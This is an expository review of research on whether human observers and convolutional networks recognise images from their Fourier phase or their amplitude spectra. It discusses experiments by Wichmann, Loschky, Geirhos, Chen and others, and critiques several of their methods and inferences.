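A more direct test is to damage the phases of a picture and ask people what it shows. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (*Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, 2006) showed people two photographs side by side for 50 milliseconds and asked which one contained an animal, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They used 700 pictures of animals and 700 of landscapes, plants and rocks. Thirteen people saw the pictures in grey and thirteen saw them in colour, and no one saw the same picture twice. Wichmann and colleagues added a random angle between −φ and +φ to the phase of every wave.

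Accuracy stayed close to 100% up to ±90° and was still above 75% at ±120°. At ±180°, where the phases are completely random, people did barely better than guessing. Wichmann and colleagues suggest that this slight advantage came from the picture's main orientations, which the amplitudes preserve and which observers could learn to use because they received feedback. Colour raised accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

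The tolerance is less surprising once we work out how much of the picture survives. With angles spread evenly between −φ and +φ, the noisy picture has an average correlation with the original of

m = sin φ / φ (φ in radians)

which is the same formula as for rounded phases. We can think of the noisy picture as a faded copy of the original, with its contrast multiplied by m, underneath a random cloud that has a similar amplitude spectrum and the remaining energy, 1 − m². At ±90° the copy keeps 64% of its contrast. At ±120° it keeps 41%, which is only 17% of the energy, and the cloud has the other 83%. At ±180° only the cloud is left.

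Phase noise therefore lowers the contrast of edges while the picture's overall contrast stays the same. To test whether this explained the errors, Wichmann and colleagues had the same people look for animals in pictures that were only faded. At 5% contrast people were guessing, and at contrasts above 25% they scored better than 75%. At matched levels of edge contrast, they did better with faded pictures than with phase noise, so lost contrast can't fully explain the errors.

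However, Wichmann and colleagues did not match the faded pictures to the phase noise quite correctly. They calculated the surviving contrast at ±120° as the cosine of the average angle, which gives 50%. They should have used the average of the cosines, which gives 41%. A picture faded to 50% should be compared with phase noise of about ±109°. Correcting this narrows the gap between the two conditions by up to 11° of noise, and it is unclear how much of the gap would remain. Fading also leaves out the cloud that phase noise adds, which could hide an animal as any other visual clutter would. The experiment doesn't separate errors caused by this clutter from errors caused by the loss of alignment at edges.

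Phase noise also moves detail around. A photograph may have grass at the bottom and smooth sky at the top, but after complete randomisation the same texture covers the whole frame. Randomisation preserves the amplitudes of the whole picture but changes those within each small region. A person who recognised scenes purely from the texture of each region would therefore fail this test too, although Morgan and colleagues' experiment with small patches suggests that amplitude describes much of that texture. Wichmann and colleagues argue that the visual system represents local edges, which are robust to phase noise because they appear at many spatial scales at once, and that it does not represent the phase of whole-picture waves at all.

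### Naming scenes

People might detect animals from a few distinctive shapes but recognise scenes from their overall layout or texture. In *The Importance of Information Localization in Scene Gist Recognition*, Loschky, Sethi and colleagues (2007) therefore tested people on ten scene categories, including beach, forest, market and street. Ninety-six students each saw 300 grey photographs. Each photograph appeared for 12 to 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and the student then said whether a category label matched it. Each student saw only one level of phase randomisation, from 0 (intact) to 1 (completely random).

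Students were right 95% of the time with intact pictures and 50% of the time, which is chance, once randomisation reached 0.6. As exposure lengthened, accuracy rose from 92% to 97% with intact pictures but stayed between 50% and 53% with heavily randomised ones. Loschky and colleagues' scale does not convert directly into the angles that Wichmann and colleagues used, and the tasks differ, so the two studies don't give a common limit on how much noise people can tolerate.

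Further experiments used altered scenes as masks, which are pictures that follow the target immediately and interrupt its processing. In a test with 72 students, intact scenes interfered most, and the interference shrank as their phases became more random, although their amplitudes never changed. Interference thus varied with phase, whereas a mask's amplitude spectrum should matter a good deal if people recognise scenes from amplitude. Intact scenes also have stronger edges, so Loschky and colleagues ran a control with intact masks whose contrast they had lowered to look like that of the random ones. Students correctly identified 77% of targets after a normal mask, 82% after a low-contrast mask and 92% after a phase-randomised mask.

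Another experiment used two kinds of mask, both with random phases. One kind had the target's own amplitudes, and the other had the amplitudes of a scene from a different category. The two kinds interfered equally, and both interfered more than white noise, which has equal amplitude at all frequencies. The general 1/f fall of amplitude with frequency in photographs therefore affects how well a picture masks a target, but the amplitude differences between categories don't seem to.

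### Why the beach result may not generalise

Loschky and Larson tested whether amplitude might be enough for a simpler decision, such as whether a scene is natural or man-made. They showed 256 grey photographs, with luminance and contrast equalised, to 160 students for 24 milliseconds each. Half of the students judged whether a scene was natural or man-made, and the other half judged its specific category, such as mountain or highway. The score measured sensitivity, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance.

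With intact pictures, people were better at telling natural scenes from man-made ones (sensitivity 0.97) than at identifying specific categories (0.93). With completely random phases, they were worse at the natural or man-made task (0.53) than at specific categories (0.62), mainly because random phases remove sharp edges, which biases people towards calling a scene natural. Fifteen of 16 students called a phase-randomised photograph of a tall building "natural".

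Amplitude can still help people distinguish some categories. Of the 28 possible pairs of the eight categories, people could tell only two apart reasonably well in both directions when randomisation was 0.6 or more. One pair was coasts and tall buildings, where people rejected the label "tall building" for 83% of coasts and the label "coast" for 72% of tall buildings. The other was open country and tall buildings, where the corresponding figures were 80% and 72%. Each pair contrasts a mostly horizontal scene with a mostly vertical one. Guyader and colleagues used beaches and cities, which are nearly the same as coasts and tall buildings, so they had picked one of the few contrasts for which amplitude is informative to people. This explains their result well, but it doesn't mean that people usually rely on amplitude to recognise scenes.

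### Giving every picture the same amplitude

Experiments with random phases show that amplitude alone is not enough for people to recognise images. Experiments that equalise amplitude test whether people do worse when it no longer differs between categories. Wichmann and Rosas (2005) gave photographs the average power spectrum of 1,476 images and showed them for 13 to 167 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask. Observers needed 20 to 30 milliseconds to detect animals with 75% accuracy, whether the pictures had their own spectrum or the average one.

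People and a classifier that uses only amplitude can do well on the same pictures for different reasons. Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Classification of Natural Scenes*, trained a linear classifier to separate animal pictures from others among 11,000 images by their amplitude spectra, then selected 400 that it had classified especially well or badly. People were faster and more accurate on the pictures it had classified well, as expected if they also used amplitude. When the researchers equalised the amplitudes, the classifier fell to chance, but people got only slightly worse. They still found the same pictures easy, so something other than amplitude had made those pictures easy for them.

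In *Animal detection in natural scenes*, Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues (2010) offer a plausible explanation for the correlation between amplitude and difficulty, which is that it could come from photographers' habits. Professional photographers often make an animal stand out from its background, which makes the animal easier to find and also changes the picture's amplitude spectrum. The pictures in the 2006 experiment with phase noise came from a commercial stock library, so people may also tolerate less noise in ordinary snapshots.

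In *How do amplitude spectra influence rapid animal detection?* (2009), Gaspar and Rousselet found that equalisation made people less accurate at detecting animals. This does not prove that people use amplitude to recognise animals, because changing the amplitude also blurs edges, which could make any object harder to see. After testing pictures with swapped amplitudes, Gaspar and Rousselet concluded that animal detection depends partly on how phase and amplitude combine. In *Ultra-rapid categorization of fourier-spectrum equalized natural images* (2011), Girard and Koenig-Robert found that macaques and humans performed similarly on equalised pictures, so the sensitivity to equalisation is apparently not limited to people.

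Amplitude may affect speed more than accuracy. *Rapid visual categorization of natural scene contexts with equalized amplitude spectrum* (2009) reports a test with natural and man-made scenes, the results of which suggested that people use amplitude to respond faster. In a second test, all pictures had the same average power spectrum and increasingly noisy phases. Accuracy hardly changed up to 50% phase noise, then dropped steeply to chance. The fastest responses relied on signs of man-made structure. As noise increased, people became more likely to answer "natural", the same bias Loschky and Larson had found.

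### Swapping amplitude between emotional scenes

Swapping amplitudes between pictures can test whether accuracy falls only because edges are damaged or also because people use amplitude as a cue to the category. If they do use it, amplitudes from the wrong category should lower accuracy more than amplitudes from the right one; if only edge damage matters, the category should make no difference. *The role of low-level image features in the affective categorization* (Rhodes, Ríos and colleagues, 2019) applied this design to unpleasant scenes. Ninety students, in three groups, saw intact pictures, pictures with the amplitude of another picture in the same category, or pictures with the amplitude of a picture in the opposite category. Each picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed by a textured mask for 67 milliseconds, and the students decided whether it was unpleasant or neutral. One block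 of trials contained scenes of mutilation and the other contained disgusting scenes, each mixed with neutral pictures.

Rhodes and colleagues first checked that amplitude contained usable information. A classifier given 80 amplitude measurements per picture separated mutilation from neutral scenes with 75% accuracy and disgusting from neutral scenes with 70%. They also measured how well waves lined up at the sharpest points of each picture. Both kinds of swap reduced this alignment by about the same amount, so the edges should not explain any difference between the swaps' effects on people.

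Both kinds of amplitude swap made people much worse at telling unpleasant scenes from neutral ones. When the amplitudes came from the same category, people still did better than chance. When they came from the opposite category, people performed at chance for mutilation scenes and below chance for disgusting scenes. The difference between the two swaps was clear for disgusting scenes but not statistically significant for mutilation scenes.

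Rhodes and colleagues scored answers by the category of the phase donor, so performance below chance means that people's answers matched the amplitude donor more often. That counts as reliance on amplitude here, although Rhodes and colleagues give amplitude at most a residual role. The cause of the reversal is uncertain. If people were simply using the amplitude spectrum, one might expect a stronger reversal for mutilation scenes, where amplitude was more informative to the classifier, but only the disgusting scenes produced a reversal.

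The reversal also didn't appear without the mask. The same students later rated the pictures from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy), again after seeing each one for 33 milliseconds. In the group with opposite-category amplitudes, the average ratings were 3.79 for pictures with the phase of a mutilation scene, 3.80 with the phase of a disgusting scene and 4.97 with the phase of a neutral scene. The ratings therefore followed the picture that supplied the phase, but they were less extreme than those for intact pictures, which were 2.08, 2.53 and 5.24. The students had already seen the pictures once, which may have helped. Still, the difference between the two tasks suggests that amplitude has most influence when a mask cuts processing short.

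### Cells that were supposed to ignore phase

Guyader and colleagues also had a biological argument. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process images, are complex cells, which respond to stripes of a certain width and direction wherever the crests fall. The standard model of such a cell has two filters that are a quarter of a cycle apart, and it squares their outputs and adds them. For stripes of contrast c and phase θ, this gives

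(c cos θ)² + (c sin θ)² = c²

so the response depends on the strength of the stripes and not on their phase. If most of the early visual system worked in this way, amplitude would be the natural basis for quick decisions.

Felsen, Touryan and colleagues (2005) found in *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* that the standard model of complex cells is incomplete. They recorded in anaesthetised cats from 36 complex cells and 14 simple cells, which, unlike complex cells, respond to the position of the stripes. They used each cell's responses to small pieces of natural images to find the pattern it preferred. Then they made random images that matched the natural ones frame by frame in overall contrast and in how strongly they contained that pattern. Under the standard model, a complex cell should respond equally to both sets.

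In the 14 complex cells they tested this way, the response increased more steeply with the strength of the preferred pattern in natural images than in random ones. Simple cells showed no such difference. Felsen and colleagues also used synthetic images with either natural power spectra or natural phases, and found that the extra sensitivity came from the regularities in phase. A complex cell can therefore respond equally to a single set of stripes at any phase and still be sensitive to how the phases of many waves are related, which defines edges. These firing rates were recorded in cats and don't show how people categorise scenes, but they contradict the assumption that complex cells pass on amplitude alone.

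### Regular patterns

People most clearly use amplitude when they look for the regular grid of blobs in the symmetry experiments by Jennings and colleagues. They were right 98% of the time, however many patches they had to search. Jennings and colleagues explain this with a model that applies filters for different stripe widths, makes all the responses positive and pools them over a larger area, which discards the exact positions of the blobs. In this model, mirror-symmetrical and random patterns give the same output, but patterns with three repeats produce an extra peak at one stripe width. The peak is larger with four repeats and largest for the regular grid.

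The search times fit the model less closely than this suggests. Each added patch lengthened the search by only about 0.04 seconds when the target was mirror-symmetrical, even though phase carries that structure. The increase was far larger when the target had three repeats, a structure carried by amplitude. Structure in the amplitude spectrum therefore makes a pattern easy to find only if the peak is strong.

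### When people rely on phase

People need the information in the phase spectrum to find animals and name scenes in photographs. This holds for exposures from 12 to 200 milliseconds and for both grey and colour pictures. Amplitude differences between categories contribute little to accuracy in these tasks, although they may speed up decisions between scenes with different main orientations.

Most of this evidence concerns sensitivity rather than reliance, because phase noise and equalisation don't put two categories in conflict. When experiments did create that conflict in brief, masked images, both the swapped primes of Guyader and colleagues and the disgusting scenes of Rhodes and colleagues shifted responses towards the amplitude donor. The claim that people follow the phase donor is therefore well supported for photographs they can view without interruption, but uncertain for the first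 few hundredths of a second before a mask. It doesn't apply to highly regular patterns.

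## 2017 to 2021: networks are tested on altered spectra, and amplitude is treated as style

From 2017, researchers ran similar tests on networks, at first without people for comparison. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, wanted to explain why convolutional networks could score well on ordinary test images but fail on adversarial ones. They hypothesised that networks learn superficial regularities shared by training and test photographs, and little about the objects. To test this, they made copies of a dataset with different Fourier statistics in which a person could still recognise everything. A network that had learned about the objects should do equally well on every copy.

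Jo and Bengio filtered CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs that are also 32 by 32 pixels. A radial filter set every wave above a certain frequency to zero. For CIFAR-10 it kept the 377 of 1,024 coefficients within a radius of 11 from zero frequency, and for SVHN it kept the 61 within a radius of 4.25. A random filter set each coefficient to zero with a probability of 0.1, separately in each colour channel. They drew this random mask once and applied it to every training and test image, so all the images lost the same waves.

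The formula for the random filter makes a separate draw for each member of a mirror-image pair. If the code then keeps only the real part of the result, 1% of waves disappear because both members drop out, and another 18% lose half their amplitude because only one does. Either way, the surviving waves keep their phases.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 for a network with 200 layers.

| Training images | Ordinary test images | Radially filtered | Randomly filtered |
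|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Radially filtered | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three kinds | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The largest gap, 28 percentage points, occurred when a network trained on randomly filtered images was tested on radially filtered ones. Gaps on SVHN were smaller, at most 7.9 points. Depth made little difference. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the gap was 20.2 points for a 92-layer network and 18.2 points for a 200-layer one.

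In the second row, a network trained on the coarser waves alone was only about one point worse on ordinary images, so those waves hold nearly all the information a network needs. Yet the network with ordinary training made more than four times as many errors when the fine waves were removed. This is sensitivity to amplitude in the terms used here, but it doesn't show that the network identified the category from the amplitude spectrum. Removing fine waves also blurs edges, so a network that recognised objects by sharp edges would fail in the same way. Blur is a less convincing explanation for the errors on randomly filtered images, which keep most of their fine detail.

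Jo and Bengio judged by eye that the filtered objects were still recognisable. They cautioned that comparing a network's generalisation with a person's is unfair, since people have seen a far wider range of lighting and viewpoints. Training the network on all three kinds of image nearly closed the gap, but they doubted that this taught it anything about objects. They compared this approach to adversarial training, which doesn't make a network immune to adversarial examples in general.

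### People and networks on the same kinds of image

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and networks on twelve kinds of distortion. One was phase noise, in seven steps from 0 to ±180°. Another was amplitude equalisation, which gave every image the average amplitude spectrum of all the test images. Six people took part in each of these two experiments. They saw each grey picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. The networks were VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training.

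If networks relied on amplitude more than people do, equalisation should reduce their accuracy more than people's, and phase noise, which leaves the amplitudes intact, should reduce it less. People were slightly more accurate than the networks on both kinds of image. The equalisation result fits the hypothesis, though equalisation also alters edges, but the phase-noise result is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

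Geirhos and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on images from the 16 categories. At ±90° of phase noise, people were right 57.4% of the time. A network trained only on ordinary colour pictures scored 23.3%, although it had matched people on undamaged grey pictures (87.8% against 86.6%). A network of the same design trained on phase noise scored 81.4%. The noisy pictures therefore held enough information for a convolutional network to do better than people, but ordinary training had not prepared it to use that information. Much of the original picture survives ±90° of noise, so these results don't show that the information was in the amplitude.

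People and ResNet-152 also made different errors. People spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories, while ResNet-152 answered "dog" or "bird" for almost all images with phase noise. A network that classified images by the amplitude spectrum of the whole picture would not be expected to do this. The experiment is weaker evidence about a network that relies on amplitude within small regions, because phase noise does alter local amplitude.

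*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the twelve experiments with newer networks and added five kinds of image, including sketches and silhouettes. Four people did the phase-noise test and four did the equalisation test, with 1,120 trials each. People's accuracy averaged below 20% at phase noise of ±150° and ±180°, so Geirhos and colleagues left those levels out of the comparison with networks. They tested 52 models, and the best were now more accurate than people on both phase-noise and equalised images.

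The averages over all 17 kinds of altered image show which models improved. The 1.3 million training images in the table come from ImageNet. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and relates each patch to every other patch.

| Model | Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50% |
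| ResNet-50, features learned without labels (SimCLR) | 1.3 million | 60% |
| Large vision transformer | 1.3 million | 71% |
| ResNet-50 type (BiT-M) | 14 million | 65% |
| ResNet-50 (SWSL) | 940 million | 68% |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73% |
| CLIP, trained on images with text | 400 million | 71% |
| Noisy Student, a convolutional network | 300 million | 83% |

The large vision transformer trained on 14 million images exceeded people's average accuracy, and Noisy Student exceeded it by a wide margin. Geirhos and colleagues found that training set size affected accuracy the most. They showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds, so people might well do better with more time.

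The older networks did slightly worse than people when amplitude was equalised, but they also did worse when amplitude was intact and the phases were noisy, and later models outperformed people on both. These comparisons therefore don't support the idea that networks in general need amplitude more than people do. The newer models don't seem to have become more like people, either. On these two kinds of image, the more robust models were no more likely than the others to make mistakes on the same pictures as people, so models and people may reach similar accuracy by using different cues.

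### Why texture is not amplitude

By then many researchers described the difference between people and networks in terms of shape and texture. The main evidence came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface appearance of another, to make 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made these from images of 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, all of which the four tested networks had classified correctly.

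People chose the shape in 95.9% of their answers that matched one of the two categories. The figure was 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Like the phase share, these percentages leave out all other answers. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks.

The preference depended on training. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface detail no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 on phase noise and every other distortion they tried except blur. However, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures was only 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

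Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so "texture" and "shape" here are not equivalent to "amplitude" and "phase". Their textures include pictures of many bottles side by side. Randomizing the phases would destroy such a pattern because the bottles have sharp edges, whereas the micro-textures described earlier survive it.

The mathematics of style transfer shows where the two ideas part. The method describes a texture by how strongly the responses of different filters in a network go together. For filters i and j, with responses fᵢ and fⱼ at each position n, it adds up the products over the whole picture. If the filters were purely linear, and the picture wrapped round at its borders, Parseval's theorem would give

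Σₙ fᵢ(n) fⱼ(n) = (1/HW) Σ Kᵢ K̄ⱼ A²

where Kᵢ and Kⱼ are the Fourier transforms of the filters, the bar marks the complex conjugate, and A is the amplitude of the picture. The phases of the picture have cancelled, so texture in this sense would depend on amplitude alone. But these networks also set negative responses to zero after each filter, and this step brings the phases back in. The rows (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, −½) both have an amplitude of 1 at every frequency, and in both the squares add up to 1. With negative values set to zero, the sums of squares become 1 and 0.75.

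When a swapped image combines the amplitude of one image with the phase of another, a network that follows texture could choose the image that supplied the phase, because the edges within the texture come mostly from that image. Outlines, such as those of tall buildings and horizons, also affect amplitude. So the share of answers in which ResNet-50 chose the texture, 77.9%, is not an estimate of how much it relies on amplitude.

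A preference for shape does not guarantee robustness either. In the 2021 comparison, networks with stronger adversarial training chose the shape more often, but average accuracy on altered images was 54.5% without adversarial training and 50.1% with the strongest.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* raises three further objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The texture pictures also contained colour and pieces of outline, such as parts of a chair. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covered a larger area than the shape. People answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline, which may have steered them towards shape.

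Burgert, Stoll and colleagues instead weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 pictures from each of 16 categories and showed them for 200 milliseconds to twenty people, who chose from written category names. To reduce texture, they smoothed each picture with a filter that largely preserves edges. To disrupt overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid.

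A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy when texture was reduced and 83% after the coarse shuffle, but only 28% after the fine shuffle. People kept 76% after the fine shuffle, and a ResNet-50 trained with modern methods kept 62%. Much of the weakness therefore came from training rather than network design. Some other convolutional networks, including EfficientNet and MobileNet, still depended heavily on local shape.

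Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The fine shuffle supports this better than the smoothing does, because it was the stronger treatment. By their own measures, the fine shuffle left only 18% of the shape, while a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture. A network that relied heavily on texture might still classify pictures correctly with half of it left. The shuffle also creates false edges where the pieces meet. Most of the pictures were those a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, so the results may not hold for harder pictures.

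The 28% result is the informative one for amplitude. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid moves pieces about 37 pixels wide without changing the amplitudes or phases within each piece. A network that recognised objects from the amplitudes within small regions should therefore tolerate the shuffle, apart from the false edges it creates, but the ResNet-50 with basic training did not.

### Amplitude as style

Meanwhile, engineers were using amplitude to help networks handle unfamiliar kinds of pictures. A network trained on one kind of picture, or domain, often does badly on another, for example when it is trained on rendered streets and tested on photographs. If amplitude held only a picture's style, engineers could change the style by changing the amplitude and keep the original labels.

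Yang and Soatto did this for semantic segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, in *FDA* (2020). Their method, Fourier Domain Adaptation, needs labelled pictures from a source domain and unlabelled ones from the target domain. It keeps a source picture's phase and replaces its amplitudes with those of a randomly chosen target picture, but only in a small block around zero frequency. The block extends from zero frequency by a fraction β of the picture's height and width in each direction. The network then trains on the resulting image with the source picture's labels.

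The effect of the swap depends heavily on the size of the block. With β = 0.01, the value in an example from *Reproducibility of "FDA"* (2021), the swap exchanges only 11 × 11 = 121 of the 250,000 coefficients of a 500 by 500 pixel picture. None of the exchanged waves repeats more than five times across or down the picture. If amplitude falls as 1/f, these waves carry about 37% of the variance in brightness, and the block also contains the coefficient that sets the average brightness and tint. The swap therefore changes lighting, colour and broad shading, but hardly touches the fine waves that make edges sharp. Because the edges stay in place, the source labels still fit the new picture pixel by pixel.

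Larger blocks transfer more of the target's appearance and disturb more of the source's. Yang and Soatto's full procedure trains three networks from scratch, each with a different β, and averages their predictions on target pictures. The averaged predictions then guide another round of training, which can include the unlabelled target pictures.

Xu and colleagues worked on domain generalisation, a harder problem in which no pictures from the target domain are available during training. Their method mixes the amplitudes of two training pictures and keeps the phases of the first:

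A_new = (1 − λ)·A₁ + λ·A₂, with λ drawn evenly between 0 and a limit η

Choosing λ at random produces many intermediate styles from the same pair of pictures. Mixing also changes the first picture less than a full swap does. In the Gaussian model used earlier, an equal mix (λ = 0.5) has a cosine of about 0.94 with the first picture, compared with 0.79 when all the amplitudes come from the second. In *Improving Out-of-Domain Robustness with Targeted Augmentation in Frequency and Pixel Spaces*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) apply the same rule within a randomly selected square of the spectrum and warn that too much mixing can introduce artefacts.

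Xu and colleagues' method also uses a second network, the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the first network's. An extra term in the loss penalises disagreement between the two networks when one is given the original picture and the other the mixed one. This pushes the first network towards giving the same answer whatever the amplitude, so any improvement comes from the mixing and the teacher together.

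Both methods treat amplitude as style. Xu and colleagues cite the work on phase and recognition as their inspiration, and state their assumption that emphasising phase will help networks generalise better. Treating amplitude as style is reasonable for lighting and tint, but less safe for amplitude as a whole, since Oliva and Torralba's program could sort scenes such as coasts and streets by amplitude alone. Mixing amplitudes between such categories discards useful evidence along with the style.

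Better results on a new domain also would not prove that amplitude is style and phase is meaning. A network that used a picture's average colour would benefit from training with varied tints, even if it ignored every other amplitude. *Semantic-Aware Mixup for Domain Generalization* (2023) keeps the assumption but argues that amplitude is not the only thing worth mixing, because the phase spectra also make a difference when pictures differ in both category and domain.

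## 2021: the claim that convolutional networks rely on amplitude, and training on recombined images

Xu and colleagues assumed that emphasising phase would help a network cope with new domains. In the same year, Chen and colleagues made the broader claim that convolutional networks tend to depend more on amplitude than on phase unless their training prevents it. They used this to explain both why networks make errors on slightly damaged pictures and why they confidently label kinds of object they have never seen. They also proposed a remedy, Amplitude-Phase Recombination (APR), which trains networks on swapped images. The claim and the remedy need separate tests, because a training method can work for reasons other than the one proposed.

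### Pictures whose label moved with the amplitude

Besides the revolver and the jigsaw puzzle, Chen and colleagues show four pairs of pictures. Two of the pairs are CIFAR-10 test images, one of an airplane and a frog, the other of a cat and a bird. A small convolutional network classified all four of these images correctly. When the researchers swapped the amplitudes within each pair, the network's answers swapped too. For example, it classified the picture with the airplane's phases and the frog's amplitudes as a frog.

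The other two pairs are house numbers from SVHN, a 5 with a 6 and a 2 with a 4. The network had trained only on CIFAR-10, which has no category for digits, but it gave the digits CIFAR-10 labels with high confidence. After the exchange, those labels also followed the amplitudes. The digits are weaker evidence about object recognition than the animals and the airplane, because neither the amplitudes nor the phases came from an object the network had learned.

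These examples test reliance in the sense used here, because the two donors would lead to different answers. They show that a convolutional network sometimes follows the amplitude donor, but they don't show how often, since Chen and colleagues selected the pairs and give no count over a larger set. If a network followed the amplitude donor in only 5% of swaps, independently for each image, both answers would change places in 0.25% of pairs. The 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, divided into 5,000 pairs, would still include about a dozen pairs like the two in the paper. To estimate reliance, one would have to swap amplitudes within randomly chosen pairs and count the answers that match the phase donor, the amplitude donor and neither.

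Colour could also account for part of the result, or possibly all of it, because a swapped image takes its average tint from the amplitude donor. Photographs of airplanes often contain a lot of blue sky, while frogs tend to sit among greens and browns. Chen and colleagues also did not test human observers. They based their statement that people still recognise the phase donor on earlier studies and on what readers can see in the printed examples.

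### Retraining on parts of the spectrum

The paper's quantitative evidence comes from ResNet-18 networks trained on altered CIFAR-10 pictures. Chen and colleagues made four versions of each picture's amplitude spectrum, one complete and three that kept only the low, middle or high frequencies. They did the same with the phase spectrum, then trained a network on each of the 16 combinations of amplitude and phase.

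Networks did better when the amplitude and the phase covered the same frequencies, so Chen and colleagues conclude that a network can learn from both. Accuracy also varied more when they changed the amplitude than when they changed the phase. They infer that networks come to rely on amplitude and neglect phase.

That inference doesn't follow, because the experiment measures what information is available to a network, which may differ from what a network uses after ordinary training. Each network learned from pictures that had already lost part of one spectrum, so its accuracy depends on what it could learn from the rest. A network trained on intact pictures can learn from both spectra and may use them in different proportions. Geirhos and colleagues had already found that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training missed much of the information that one trained on phase noise could use.

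The way Chen and colleagues filled the gaps left by their filters also favours amplitude. A wave with zero amplitude has no phase, so they replaced every zero the filters left with 1, in both the amplitude and phase spectra. An amplitude of 1 is very small at low frequencies. A wave that crosses an ordinary CIFAR picture once or twice has an amplitude in the tens if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and in the thousands if they run from 0 to 255. Setting it to 1 therefore almost removes the wave and makes the information in its phase very faint.

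For phase, the replacement value of 1 means an angle of one radian, or 57°. Both waves of a mirror-image pair receive this angle, although a real-valued image needs opposite angles. If the code then keeps only the real part of the result, the phase becomes 0° and every amplitude in the gap shrinks to 54%, so the relative strengths of those waves stay the same. Removing amplitude therefore damages the information in both spectra, while removing phase mostly damages only one. Accuracy could vary more with amplitude for that reason alone.

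### What noise does to the two spectra

Chen and colleagues also looked for the cause of networks' errors on damaged images. They added Gaussian noise too faint to see to 1,000 random CIFAR-10 images, then plotted the high-frequency amplitudes with t-SNE, a method that maps complicated data in two dimensions and mostly places similar items close together. The noisy images appeared apart from the clean ones. In the supplement, Chen and colleagues report the same for adversarial images. Both the noisy and the adversarial images differed from the originals in their amplitudes at middle and high frequencies, but not at low frequencies.

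The result for Gaussian noise agrees with a simple calculation. For a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the supplement counts frequencies above 16 cycles per picture as high. Only diagonal waves in the corners of the frequency grid qualify, about 230 of the 1,024 coefficients. If amplitude falls as 1/f, these hold about 3% of the variance in a picture's brightness. Gaussian noise is on average equally strong at every frequency, so about 22% of its energy falls in the corners, and it can easily outweigh the picture there even when it is negligible in the picture as a whole.

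Chen and colleagues also say that common perturbations have little influence on phase, but they don't plot any phases. The statement is wrong for noise, which adds a small random arrow to each coefficient. The part along the original arrow changes the amplitude, the part at right angles changes the phase, and the two parts are equally large on average. If the noise is 40% as strong as a wave, it typically changes the wave's amplitude by about 28% and turns its phase by about 16°, which moves the arrow's tip equally far. The waves with the most disturbed amplitudes therefore also have the most disturbed phases.

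Some other forms of damage, such as lower contrast and Gaussian blur, fit the account better because they change only amplitudes. Lowering contrast multiplies every amplitude except the constant term's by the same factor. But failure on these pictures shows only that a network is sensitive to amplitude, perhaps because it needs sharp or strong edges.

Chen and colleagues also conflate fine detail with amplitude. To support their claim, they cite earlier work showing that convolutional networks use high-frequency components that people barely perceive. But these components have phases as well as amplitudes. A filter that removes the components removes both, so an experiment with such a filter can't show whether the network was using amplitude or phase.

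A second set of plots compares CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, which has different categories. The amplitudes of the two collections overlap completely in every frequency band. Chen and colleagues reason that a network that relies on amplitude would therefore mistake unfamiliar objects for familiar ones. The overlap would be stronger evidence for this if a similar plot of the phases had separated the two collections. But raw phases change whenever an object moves, so t-SNE would probably have mixed those up too.

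### Two assumptions and two corollaries

Chen and colleagues set out their theory formally. Assumption 1 is that a convolutional network "without effective training restrictions" tends to perceive amplitude more than phase. Assumption 2 is that over-dependence on amplitude may cause both the sensitivity to common perturbations and the overconfidence about unfamiliar images. From these they draw two corollaries:

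1. There is an image that such a network can't classify robustly when its amplitudes change by a permitted amount and its phases stay the same.
2. There is a familiar image and an unfamiliar one such that, if we combine the amplitude of the first with the phase of the second, the network confidently gives the label of the first.

They give no proof, arguing instead that earlier work establishes the first corollary and that their swapped pictures confirm the second. Each corollary asserts only that an example exists. A network that classified 99% of swapped pictures according to the image that supplied the phase could satisfy both, so confirming them adds little support for Assumption 1.

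The paper also offers a reason why phase should matter for recognition. The real part of a Fourier coefficient is the brightness under the positive half of a cosine pattern minus the brightness under its negative half. The imaginary part is calculated the same way from a sine pattern. Each coefficient therefore compares the brightness of four sets of regions, or templates. Because the phase is calculated from these comparisons, Chen and colleagues say that the phase spectrum contains the templates and that they help to recover an object's structure.

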